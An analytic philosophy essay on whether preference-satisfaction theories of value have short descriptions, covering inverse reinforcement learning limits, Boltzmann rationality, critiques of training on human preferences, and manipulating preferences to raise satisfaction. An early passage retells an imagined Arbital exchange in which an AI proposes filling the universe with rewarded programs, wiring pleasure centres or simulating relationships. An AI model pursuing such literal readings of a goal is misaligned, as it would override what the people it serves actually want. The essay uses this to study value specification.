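A defender of the thesis would probably object that the worlds with the highest scores on W might contain people with trivial, easily satisfied desires, and that we wouldn't think those worlds good. A satisfaction theorist could accept this prediction but reply that our judgment of those worlds only reflects our present preferences, so relying on it means judging W by V. Facts about description length don't seem able to settle this disagreement, which is about whether the things we care about now should count in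 a world where nobody cares about them.

### Number of goods and length of description

A theory of value can have one kind of basic good or several, and in either case its description can be short or long. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of good | People's getting whatever they want, in any world (W) | "Worthwhile happiness", if defining it takes a long series of independent facts |
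| Several kinds of good | Diamond and gold, each good in itself | Frankena's list, or all the things that people now want (V on the object reading) |

Nobody holds that diamond and gold are the only two goods, but that theory would be pluralist and still need only a short description. Diamond is carbon whose atoms form a certain lattice, and gold is the element with 79 protons. A programmer could define both much more briefly than friendship, even though a theory with friendship as its only good would be monist.

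In an imagined conversation on Arbital, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The programmer objects that relationships have to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one to be happy about. The AI couldn't have worked out any of the programmer's answers from the earlier ones, so each answer makes the description longer.

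Hedonism is the usual example of a simple theory, and it might seem to belong in the same cell as W. A strict hedonist could end the conversation quickly, because she doesn't require relationships to be real and has to accept the wire if it produces enough pleasure. Most of the length in Arbital's example comes from specifying what "worthwhile" means.

But the hedonist does have to answer the AI's first suggestion by deciding whether a tiny program that receives a high reward feels pleasure. For that, she needs a definition of pleasure that applies to any physical system. Hedonism has a short description if pleasure is a single quality that a future science of the mind could define in a few lines, but the definition could be very long if pleasure is a mixed collection of states that human brains happen to group together.

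A single word may need a long definition. Arbital compares the problem to writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, which it regards as impossible. Programs can now recognise cats very well, but they learned to do it from large numbers of pictures, and they are far longer than the word "cat".

A hedonist could avoid defining pleasure by saying that it is whatever state people are in when they are enjoying themselves, which someone could identify by examining their brains. The description of pleasure would then be short *given* the facts about people, as V is. The desire theory has a similar problem, since W needs a definition of "want" that covers every possible world. If there is no short definition, W does not have a short description.

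### Simple values and complicated futures

The length of a description of someone's values is a poor guide to how complicated the world will be if they get their way. The aim of winning at Go is easy to state, but strong players need extremely intricate play to achieve it. The LessWrong Wiki gives the example of survival, a single desire that leads to innumerable actions and subsidiary goals. The variety of people's actions therefore doesn't by itself show that human values are complex. The wiki's reason for calling them complex is that people also want many things besides survival.

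"Complicated" means something slightly different here than in the complexity thesis. If a short program alone produces an intricate pattern, such as the digits of π, the pattern has a short description, however hard it is for us to predict. But people who pursue a simple aim usually do so in a world that already contains a lot of information, and the result reflects that information. This is especially true of a preference utilitarian who accepts W. Her standard is short, but if the people around her want symphonies, wetlands and quiet mornings, she will try to bring about a world with all three.

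Complex values can also lead to a simple future. The six wants of Ana, Bo and Chandra have a total strength of 30. Suppose Bo also wants there to be as many tulips as possible, with a strength of 0.001 for each tulip. In a garden of a thousand tulips, this desire counts for only 1 and makes little difference. But someone who had the wealth of a galaxy and wanted to maximise the total would need very little of it to satisfy the original six wants, and would use the rest to grow tulips. If the tulips needed the space that the three people occupied, 60,001 of them would outweigh the difference between satisfying all six wants and frustrating all six. The future would consist almost entirely of tulips, even though Bo's extra desire makes the description of V slightly longer.

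The example assumes that the total strength of Bo's desires for tulips grows without limit as the number of tulips increases. If he cared less about each additional tulip, so that even an unlimited number counted for no more than 1 in total, the tulips could never outweigh his children or Chandra's wetland. The shape of a very rich future may therefore depend less on how many things people want than on which desires are still unsatisfied when they already have a great deal.

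## Can a short rule identify what people want?

In the example of Ana, Bo and Chandra, the program R took only 2,000 bits, and the facts about people supplied nearly everything else. The 2,000-bit figure was invented and may be far too low. Before R can add up people's preferences, it needs an identification rule, a procedure that takes facts about a person and returns that person's preferences. "Satisfy preferences" is a short rule only if this procedure is also short.

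### What the rule has to decide

The rule must specify who counts. Bo does, but it is less obvious whether a newborn baby does, or a computer program that pursues goals. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, requires consciousness. On his view, an advanced computer might have desires, but satisfying them would do it no good because it isn't aware of anything. This requirement can be stated in one word, but a programmer would need a definition of consciousness that applies to any physical system, much as the hedonist needed a definition of pleasure.

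The rule also has to pick out a person's desires from everything else about her. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes two senses of desire, and the rule could use either. In one sense, which Heathwood calls behavioural desire, a person desires something if she is disposed to try to get it. In the other, she desires it if she finds it genuinely appealing. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines finishing a morning's work and longing for a walk in the fresh air. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling would say that he didn't want to visit the man at all. That is true in the sense that the visit didn't appeal to him, but he still had a behavioural desire to go.

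The choice between these senses affects how well off people are. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say that you are full, your friend eats it, and you never wish you had chosen differently. This looks like a small sacrifice, but in the behavioural sense you got what you wanted most, so the theory implies that you acted in your own interest. Heathwood counts only attraction, which makes your choice a sacrifice, and argues that the same restriction deals with compulsions. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is strangely disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant but makes him want another dose very strongly every morning, and then keeping him well supplied. If being disposed to get something were enough, each dose would make the addict's life go better.

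Behavioural desire is fairly easy to define as a state that disposes someone to act in ways that would bring about a certain result if her beliefs were true. Heathwood doesn't claim to have a strict definition of attraction, and conveys the idea with examples and words such as "appeal" and "enthusiasm". Human readers can follow this explanation easily, but it would be hard to turn into a program. The more plausible version of the theory therefore seems to need the longer rule, unless attraction turns out to be a single brain mechanism that can be described in a few lines.

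The two senses also need different measures of strength. For behavioural desires, strength depends on what you would choose, and what you would choose next if that weren't available. This naturally gives a ranking, but the welfare formula needs amounts. Measuring strength by choice can also give strange results. In a case from Fred Feldman, Lois is at a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she thinks she wouldn't want that either. She would pay more to avoid being eaten than for almost anything else she wants that day. Measured by choice, her desire is enormous and it is satisfied, yet her day is hardly better than if she had never thought about it. The strength of an attraction seems better to add up, but it is harder to measure because people's choices don't always follow it.

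Finally, the rule has to specify which desires matter. Heathwood lists eight restrictions that philosophers have proposed, such as counting only informed desires, only desires about one's life as a whole, only desires about oneself, or only desires that aren't moral, and he rejects them all. If a theorist could adopt or drop each restriction separately, there would be 256 combinations, so specifying her choice would take only 8 bits, though defining the restrictions would take far more.

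Parfit's example of a stranger on a train shows how difficult the definitions can be. Parfit wants the stranger to be cured but never learns that it happened. Forrester objects to counting only desires about your own life, because the boundary is vague and in the wrong place. He imagines an author under a repressive regime whose friend smuggles his manuscript abroad and publishes it to great success, without the author ever finding out. The author's desire was about his own life if any desire is, but he seems to gain no more from the success than Parfit gains from the cure. On Forrester's view, you benefit only while you want something, have it and are aware that you have it. If Parfit later learned that the stranger had recovered, he would feel relieved and could benefit then.

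Awareness in this sense requires knowledge, not just a lucky guess, so the rule now needs a definition of knowledge too. Someone who agreed with Nozick that how things feel isn't all that matters might also insist that the author did benefit. Requiring awareness can also change the totals. If unnoticed frustrations dropped out along with unnoticed satisfactions, Ana's busy year would score 6 instead of 2, because she never suspects that her friends' praise is false. The busy year would then beat the quiet one by 12 to 8. For a preference utilitarian, the stranger's own desire to live counts whether or not Parfit's desire does. But if Parfit's desire counts too, a patient who had met a thousand sympathetic passengers would matter more than one who had travelled alone.

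### Reading goals from behaviour

Even if a theorist could settle all this, she would still have to find out what a particular person wants. The obvious evidence is what the person does. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences", and computer scientists call inferring a goal from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this evidence isn't enough, even if we favour simple explanations.

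Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. The policy says what she would do in every possible situation. The goal, which they call a reward function, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a goal into a policy, and includes all her skill, bias and weakness. A planner and a goal fit the person if the planner, given that goal, produces her policy. They assume the observer already knows her whole policy and how the environment works. This assumption favors the observer, but it also means that watching her for longer can't help.

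For any goal, there is a planner that ignores the goal and still produces the person's policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. This could matter a great deal to an AI trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best available. The theorem implies that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some goal the person might have.

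Suppose that builders start work at dawn and Bo shuts his window. Here are three explanations:

| | Score for shutting it | Score for leaving it open | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo wants quiet and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher score |
| Bo wants noise and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower score |
| Bo has no goal | 0 | 0 | Shuts the window whatever the scores are |

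All three explanations predict that Bo shuts the window. An AI that adopted his goal would ask the builders to stop if he wants quiet, hire more of them if he wants noise, and do nothing if he has no goal. Watching him find a good teacher for his children wouldn't show which explanation is right, because an anti-rational father who wanted them to fail would do the same. Asking him wouldn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, and a man who wanted noise and always did the worst thing for his own goal would say that he liked quiet.

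Nobody would seriously think that Bo is anti-rational, and the natural objection is that this explanation is needlessly complicated. When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. So Armstrong and Mindermann measure the description length of each pair of planner and goal.

Any pair that fits a policy also generates it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the goal. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But anyone who has that program can make some absurd pairs by adding a few lines:

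- a planner that always produces this policy, with a goal that scores everything 0;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate score, with a goal that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate score, with the same goal multiplied by −1.

If the shortest program for Bo's policy is a million bits long and the extra lines add 100, each of these pairs is about 1,000,100 bits long, which is close to the minimum. The pair that takes the highest score agrees with common sense about the window. But over a whole life it implies that Bo wants to do exactly what he does, and that even mistakes such as his drink from the polluted river achieve his goal perfectly.

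The same method reverses the sensible pair of planner and goal, whatever they are. If we multiply Bo's true goal by −1 and have the planner multiply any goal it receives by −1 before acting on it, the two changes cancel out. Bo behaves exactly as before, and the description is only a few bits longer. Length does little to tell the two pairs apart because a program that minimises a number is about as short as one that maximises it. A program that minimises noise describes a sensible man if he dislikes noise, and an anti-rational one if he wants it.

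### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would select the wrong answer. They don't prove this, and they point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem. They argue that the sensible pair has to describe people's biases precisely. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and that a person's assessment of her own values can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one.

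These arguments are weaker than the ones about the absurd pairs. A sensible account of Bo would be long, but so is his policy. If his brain contains something like a goal and a planner, running them might be the shortest way to generate his behaviour, and the sensible pair would then be about as short as any. A similar argument would also apply to physics, where you could replace the laws and initial conditions with a complete list of events and a law that adds nothing to it, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

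Someone who only wants to predict what Bo will do, though, can use any pair that fits, whereas someone who wants to satisfy his preferences needs to know which part of the pair counts as his goal. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer than the sensible one, and that difference could depend on the programming language. It seems safest to conclude that we can't rely on simplicity to rule out terrible answers. Penalising slow programs doesn't help much, because a planner that just produces the policy runs about as fast as the policy does.

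### What would break the tie

People constantly interpret each other's behaviour, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so the identification rule has to include them.

Some rules for inferring what people want from their choices are very short. Many researchers use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility for her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the best option. Suppose quiet is worth 1 more unit of utility to Bo than noise, and β is 2. The odds that he shuts the window are then e² to 1, or about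 7 to 1. Reversing the signs of both β and *U* gives the same odds, so the model also allows an anti-rational Bo, who prefers noise but tends to choose what he likes less. Researchers exclude him by requiring β to be positive, which adds almost nothing to the rule's length.

The formula doesn't determine how strong a desire is. If quiet were worth 2 more to Bo and β were 1, the odds would again be e² to 1. A strong desire in someone erratic can produce the same odds as a weaker desire in someone consistent. This is a serious problem for a preference utilitarian, who has to know whether to add 1 or 2 to the total.

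The model also treats all mistakes as random. If a man avoids the dentist every time, the model implies that he doesn't care much about his teeth. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming instead that people make rational use of limited time and brainpower. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An AI that assumed this could learn what someone wanted from a plan that failed, and it would give more weight to choices the person had thought about for longer. The suggestion is attractive because one short principle could replace a long catalogue of biases, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it may avoid the problem of the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that people's biases were rational in their ancestors' environments. They objected that it seems extremely difficult to apply and wrongly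 assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The second objection has less force against a theory that accounts only for the effort of thinking.

The other way to break the tie is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She might want to win his money, or she might want to seduce him by letting him win. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling could serve either, depending on whether she judges her chances by the cards or by Bob's confidence. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are better than even, which would mean she wants the money. If she instead estimates them from Bob's manner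 and calls when she expects to lose, she wants to seduce him. This works only if we know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and those parts aren't labeled in a brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to identify what people want. It doesn't rule out a short identification rule, because R also receives facts about people's brains.

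### Are preferences the right data?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection. In decision theory, a preference ranks one option above another without recording why. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate things. If you know only that Ana preferred one concert to another, you can't tell whether she liked the music or the short journey home, so you will predict her choice badly when the next concert offers only one of these.

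On this account, people judge their options by several separate standards, weigh the results against each other if they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can't weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not think them equally good. A utility function must give each country a number, so it can't represent her attitude.

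The paper also criticises how developers use preferences in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train it to produce more of the kind they rated highly. But these people are usually answering a question such as which reply is more helpful, rather than saying what they want. Even asking what they want can mislead. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but still judge, after considering the writers' rights, that it shouldn't write them. The paper treats such answers as information about what we care about. It recommends that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should agree on those standards.

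*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people's preferences come in layers, over different time horizons and at different levels of abstraction, and it is unclear which layer has authority. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target altogether, because even coherent and locally legitimate ones often drive societies towards dysfunction.

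A desire theorist can accept much of this. Someone's rating of a chatbot's reply is at best evidence about what she wants, not a desire for anything the reply describes. Ana's desire to finish a symphony is still hers even though she constructed it from her opinions about music, and an identification rule can use those opinions to predict what else she would want. If a society is dysfunctional because people end up without most of what they want, the formula already counts that.

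The points about gaps and layers are harder to answer. If Ana can't compare finishing her symphony with hearing the truth about it, the figures of 6 and 4 don't describe her preferences. The rule could instead return a partial ranking, or several numbers as in Sen's vector view, but then there will sometimes be no total to maximise. If her passing wishes conflict with her long-term commitments, the rule has to specify which to count or how to weigh them. A theorist who counts every layer avoids choosing between them but still needs a common scale to weigh them.

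### What a trained model adds

Language models offer a different way to write the rule. They learn how people use words such as "honest" and "helpful" from enormous amounts of text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought language models might approximate the meanings of many such concepts, but were poor models of people on their own because they struggled to reason with combinations of concepts. They proposed putting the language models' knowledge into a more structured model of how people decide. Their assessment was of the models of 2024, so it is weak evidence about what later ones can do.

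A programmer with a good model might not have to define "want" at all. She could tell the system to use the concept the model had learned from human writing, which is full of the assumptions people use to interpret each other. In novels, letters and advice columns, people assume that a man who shuts his window against noise wants quiet. The rule could then be much shorter, because the model would have learned this part from the data.

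The model, though, is mostly a store of data that somebody has put into a convenient form. Its training program is short compared with the model itself, and most of the remaining information comes from what people wrote, which is already among the facts about people. Given all those facts, a program could in principle train the model for itself. So if specifying the training, including the choice of texts, took 100,000 bits, having the model ready-made would shorten the rule by at most about 100,000 bits.

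The programmer also needs some normative assumptions. A model that has learned to imitate text can predict what people would *say* Bo wants. To treat this as what he does want, she has to assume that people are usually right about each other. That assumption is short and reasonable, but she also has to decide whose opinion to use and how to word the question. If the model were asked whether Gosling wanted to visit his acquaintance, its answer would depend on how it interpreted "want." Another difficulty, raised on Arbital, is that examples may never reveal some of the distinctions that matter. If every worthwhile life in the training data belonged to someone conscious, the data would not show whether a worthwhile life requires consciousness.

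### How long the rule might be

Suppose the identification rule is long, so that R takes a million bits instead of 2,000. The wants of Ana, Bo and Chandra took 60,000 bits to describe, so nearly all the complexity would be in the rule. For eight billion people, the earlier upper estimate of the content was 160 trillion bits. The rule would be less than a hundred-millionth of that, and it wouldn't grow when someone came to want something new. Even if people's wants overlapped so much that ten million bits could describe them all, the rule would be only a tenth as long as the content. The extra length in the rule would specify what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. The particular things people want, such as symphonies and wetlands, would still be described in the content.

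A long rule matters much more for W, the function that scores each possible world by the preferences of whoever lives there, because the rule makes up most of W's description. Using a model trained on human writing wouldn't shorten it, because W would have to include the model and also recognise desires in creatures that had never written anything. If the right way to tell a desire from a mistake depends on human judgements as variable as Armstrong and Mindermann describe, W contains a lot of information about humans.

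## Satisfying preferences by changing them

Bo wants quiet mornings, and the builders start work at dawn. A friend who wanted to help could persuade the builders to start later. If she were a good enough hypnotist, she could instead make Bo want noise at dawn just as strongly. Bo would want something and get it in both cases, so the welfare formula would add 2 in each.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke asks when a preference utilitarian should satisfy preferences by changing them rather than by changing the world. Utilitarians usually take people's preferences as given and try to change the world. If someone is starving, we should give him food, not make him want to die. Zinke points out that the basic principle doesn't explain this, because it requires only as much satisfaction as possible. She defends what she calls liberal preference utilitarianism,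 which allows both methods.

### When it seems right to change a preference

Zinke's first case is Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents can't make the dream come true. If they want Ann to get what she wants, they will have to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. (Zinke also suggests punk.)

In the second case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together. Suppose her preference has strength 6 and his has strength 5. The mountains then give a total of 6 − 5 = 1, and the sea gives 5 − 6 = −1. If somebody gets Ben to love the mountains as much as he now loves the sea, the mountains give 6 + 5 = 11.

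In both cases, the preference that disappears would probably have been frustrated. The cases are therefore good evidence that it can be right to remove a preference, but weaker evidence that giving someone a new one has any value. Ann's parents would spare her the frustration even if they ended her dream without replacing it.

Ann may also want nobody to talk her out of her ambition. Zinke replies that a utilitarian should change that preference first. If Ann has preferences about her preferences at many levels, the change should start at the highest level. Zinke admits one exception, a preference that nobody should interfere with that preference itself. Nobody can remove it without frustrating it, but enough satisfaction of other preferences could outweigh that loss.

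This reply is consistent, but it leaves people with very little protection. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then makes her want, as strongly as possible, everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. The machine produces as much satisfaction as possible, so liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we should plug everybody in. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, and addresses the rest of her paper to readers who agree.

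She then considers whether we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible. This principle would fit all these cases, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If satisfaction is all that matters, it is hard to see why the preferences people already have should come first. The natural explanation is that people should shape their own preferences, which seems to make autonomy a second basic value.

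### A green light that is always on

The case of Ana, Bo and Chandra illustrates how such a change would affect what their theory counts as good. In option X, Ana finishes her symphony and hears the truth about it, and Bo gets flourishing children and quiet mornings. Chandra doesn't prove her theorem, and her wetland disappears. Option X satisfies wants worth 20 of the original 30.

In option Y, somebody replaces all six wants. Each of the three now has a single wish, of strength 10, to see a green light. There is one outside their homes, and it is always on. None of the things they originally wanted comes about. If we count only satisfied wants, the scores are:

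| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reading | 20 | 30 |
| Object reading, tied to the original wants | 20 | 0 |

A satisfaction theorist counts cases of wanting something and getting it, and Y contains more such cases than X. An object theorist who keeps to the original wants assigns value to six particular things, none of which exists in Y. The disagreement depends on keeping those wants fixed. On van Roojen's version of the object reading, different desires would have made different things good, so Y also scores 30.

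The rule is the same in both options, but in Y people no longer want a variety of things. Under the theory, a symphony, the truth and a child's flourishing are no longer good for anyone. Defining the six wants took 60,000 bits in the earlier figures. Even if defining the wish to see a green light took 10,000, the description of what these people want would shrink to a sixth of its length, while the program R would stay at 2,000 bits. W, the short function that scores each world by the preferences of whoever lives there, wouldn't change either.

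A preference-satisfaction theory therefore gives its followers no direct reason to keep people's wants varied. In the tulip example, a desire Bo already had took over a very rich future. Here, the person maximising satisfaction creates the desire, and has every reason to choose one that is easy to satisfy.

Subtracting frustrated wants widens Y's lead over X. X falls from 20 to 10, because Chandra still wants her theorem and her wetland. Y stays at 30 if former wants don't count, because the three no longer want anything they lack.

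A utilitarian could object that manipulating people has bad effects, or that nobody could carry out such a change. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, accepts that there are probably indirect reasons against involuntary manipulation, but says that manipulation would not always be better for people, even when it increased their well-being. It adds that reprogramming artificial minds may well become possible. In any case, the example is about which outcome is better, and the formula ranks Y higher even if nobody could bring it about.

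### Parfit's drug and desires about a whole life

Parfit's addictive drug, with its daily craving and endless supply, also creates desires and satisfies them. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, which adds up all of a person's desires, the drug is an enormous benefit. If each morning's craving has a strength of 5, forty years of injections add 73,000 to the addict's welfare, compared with 10 for everything Ana originally wanted. Parfit found it very hard to believe that the drug would make anyone's life go better.

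His alternative was to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Few people who thought about their lives this way would want to be addicts, even with a free supply. If Ana prefers a life without the drug, that preference explains why addiction would be bad for her, however many cravings it would let her satisfy.

This answer works because the drug doesn't change Ana's opinion of her life, but the change in option Y could. If somebody also replaces her desires about the shape of her life, she will want to spend it looking at a green light, and that desire will be satisfied. Heathwood's proposal to count only what people find genuinely appealing has the same limitation. It excludes an addict's craving for something that doesn't attract him, but it would count Ana's desire if she found the light beautiful.

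Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, objects to global theories for a different reason. He argues that they amount to the view that your life goes well if you judge that it does. You could then give yourself the best possible life by deciding that you have one, perhaps because Paris is the capital of France.

A desire theorist can reply that wanting something for your life is different from judging how well it is going. Ana can announce that her life is going perfectly, but she can't so easily stop wanting it to include a finished symphony. Elijah Millgram argues in *Preferences*, a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), that we can't normally acquire desires just by deciding to have them. Plant's other objection is harder to answer. A dog presumably has no desires about its life as a whole, so a theory that counts only global desires implies that setting the dog on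 fire wouldn't be bad for it.

### Does a new satisfied preference add anything?

John Rawls complained that people who value satisfaction must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more of it. Brian Barry replied in 1989 that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, but neither good nor bad to give them new wants and satisfy those.

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) calls Barry's position reactive. On the opposite, proactive view, you benefit directly from acquiring a new desire that you then satisfy. The welfare formula is proactive because it adds up satisfied desires wherever they come from.

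Each view has some appeal. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems to do her good, and a person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. The proactive view also explains more easily why death is bad for a newborn baby. The baby has no significant desires about its long-term future, but it would have acquired and satisfied many.

On the other side, Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. Changing desires to fit the world also seems backward, like changing the world to fit beliefs. We wouldn't congratulate a man who wrongly believed a house was burning and then set fire to it to make his belief true. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for a person should suit her as she is. If a hypnotist gives her new desires, she may get what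 she wants, but only because he has changed her to suit it.

The hobby example supports the proactive view less than it seems to. A hobby usually brings enjoyment, company and new skills, while Kate gets only a wish and a red tree. If the enjoyment explains why the hobby seems beneficial, the example supports hedonism at least as well as it supports a desire theory.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. He calls this view antifrustrationism. The formula would then drop its first term:

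welfare of a person = − total strength of their frustrated desires

Peter Singer compares the view to a ledger in which a new desire is a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. If we give Kate the pill and then paint the tree, she ends up where she started. But if she already wants the tree painted, painting it makes her better off because it removes a frustration.

The drawback is that no life can score above 0. A life in which you got everything you wanted would be no better for you than never having been born, and a life with even one frustrated desire would be worse. Fehige accepts this, but Dietz expects most people to hesitate, and points out that this implication has little to do with what made the reactive view attractive. Rosati's worry about hypnosis, for example, doesn't come from pessimism about life.

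Antifrustrationism also doesn't rule out the green light. In X, only Chandra's frustrated wants count, and they total 10, so X scores −10 and Y scores 0. Removing all six wants without replacing them would also score 0. Antifrustrationism removes the reason to create new preferences, which was the second step of Zinke's machine, but it still gives us a reason to delete the unsatisfied ones.

### Adaptive preferences

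People's wants also change without machines or drugs. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished preferences that adjust unconsciously to what is available from the deliberate shaping of one's own character. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little. If we measure their welfare by how far they get what they want, their deprivation will look smaller than it is.

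Martha Nussbaum responded by basing political principles on a list of central human capabilities instead of on existing preferences. This deals with the problem, but it puts a varied list of goods into the theory. A desire theorist who wants to keep the short rule could try to exclude desires that arise in the wrong way.

Dietz doubts that this would work. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone want to own *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she seems better off once she gets the book. The same is surely true of someone who has learned to hope only for a second meal, and gets it. The restriction also leaves us with a reason to create as many satisfied desires as possible, provided they have respectable origins.

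It is also unclear which origins make a preference acceptable. Fehige and Wessels mention brainwashing, disease and an unfair upbringing as standard examples of a "fishy history", but add that what counts as fishy is debatable. Ann's preferences adapt to her circumstances when she gives up singing, and that seems sensible. Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection. On that view Ann's new preferences would count, but so would those of a poor person who had sincerely come to approve of wanting little.

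### Counting only actual preferences

The most direct way to apply Barry's slogan is actualism, the view that how well off you would be in any possible world depends on how well that world satisfies the desires you actually have. If the three people stay in X, their actual wants are the original six, so X scores 20 and Y scores 0.

Suppose instead that someone brings about Y. If we set aside their earlier wants, their actual wants are for the light to be on, so Y scores 30. But X also scores 30, because the light would have been on there too. Actualism therefore never implies that changing their wants made them better off than they would have been in X.

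Dietz is not satisfied, because before anything happens, the person deciding whether to change the three people's wants knows that they will score 30 if she does and 20 if she doesn't, which looks like a reason to change them. He also reports Eden Lin's objection that actualism can imply you would have been well off in a world where all the desires you had there were frustrated. For example, once Y has happened, all three would count as perfectly well off in a world where their six original wants were frustrated, provided that they saw the light.

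A theory that ties value to actual wants can also favor outcomes that frustrate the people who would live in them. On Rabinowicz's object reading, our actual preferences settle what would be valuable even in situations where people want other things. Van Roojen says that this view can recommend "decidedly anti-utilitarian choices" in those situations. Suppose Ana, Bo and Chandra had grown up caring only about the light, and switching it off would save the wetland. Judged by their actual wants, switching it off would gain 5 and lose nothing, but it would frustrate wants worth 30 that they would have in that situation and satisfy nobody. To avoid this, van Roojen lets the goods vary with what people in each situation want, but that restores Y's score of 30.

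Counting only present desires is no better. Saving for your old age is good for you even if you don't care about it yet. Dietz also imagines a bystander who knows that a hypnotist is about to make a woman want *The Song of Roland*. If the bystander orders her a copy, he seems to benefit her, although she doesn't want it yet.

Dietz therefore tries excluding a desire only from the perspective of whoever is deciding whether it will exist. The person who could bring about Y can't count the desires she would create, but a neighbour with no control over the matter can. Strangely, the neighbour would then have to think that the person who brought about Y had done the three people a favour. The proposal also makes a person's welfare depend on who is assessing it and when.

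### Preferences people used to have

None of these calculations settles whether the original wants still count after someone has removed them. Rønnow-Rasmussen raises a problem about such wants in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, but it concerns preferences people held in the past about how things should be now, not preferences that somebody creates.

In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling but now has some interest in it. Suppose her old preference had a strength of 8 and her new one has a strength of 3. If both count in full, keeping the house scores 8 − 3 = 5 and selling it scores −5. Tom should then keep the house, frustrating his sister's current preference to satisfy her old one, which Rønnow-Rasmussen finds counterintuitive.

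A utilitarian could ignore past preferences altogether. One way to justify this is to value only the pleasure people feel when they get what they want. But many people want their children to be happy whether or not they ever know about it, and this theory would give no value to fulfilling that wish unless the parents felt pleasure from it.

The utilitarian could also count only some past preferences. Parfit suggested that many desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence, as when you want to go swimming tomorrow if you still feel like it. These can be ignored once you no longer have them, but not every desire is conditional in this way. The utilitarian could instead count past preferences only when they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that, on Moore's account, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, so the intrinsic value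 of satisfying a past preference can't depend on whether that preference conflicts with a present one.

The one way out he sees is to treat the satisfaction of each preference as its own kind of value and judge each case separately. The sister's old wish might then count for nothing while someone else's past wish counted for a lot. But this means giving up the claim that there is one basic value, which he doesn't think a utilitarian can do.

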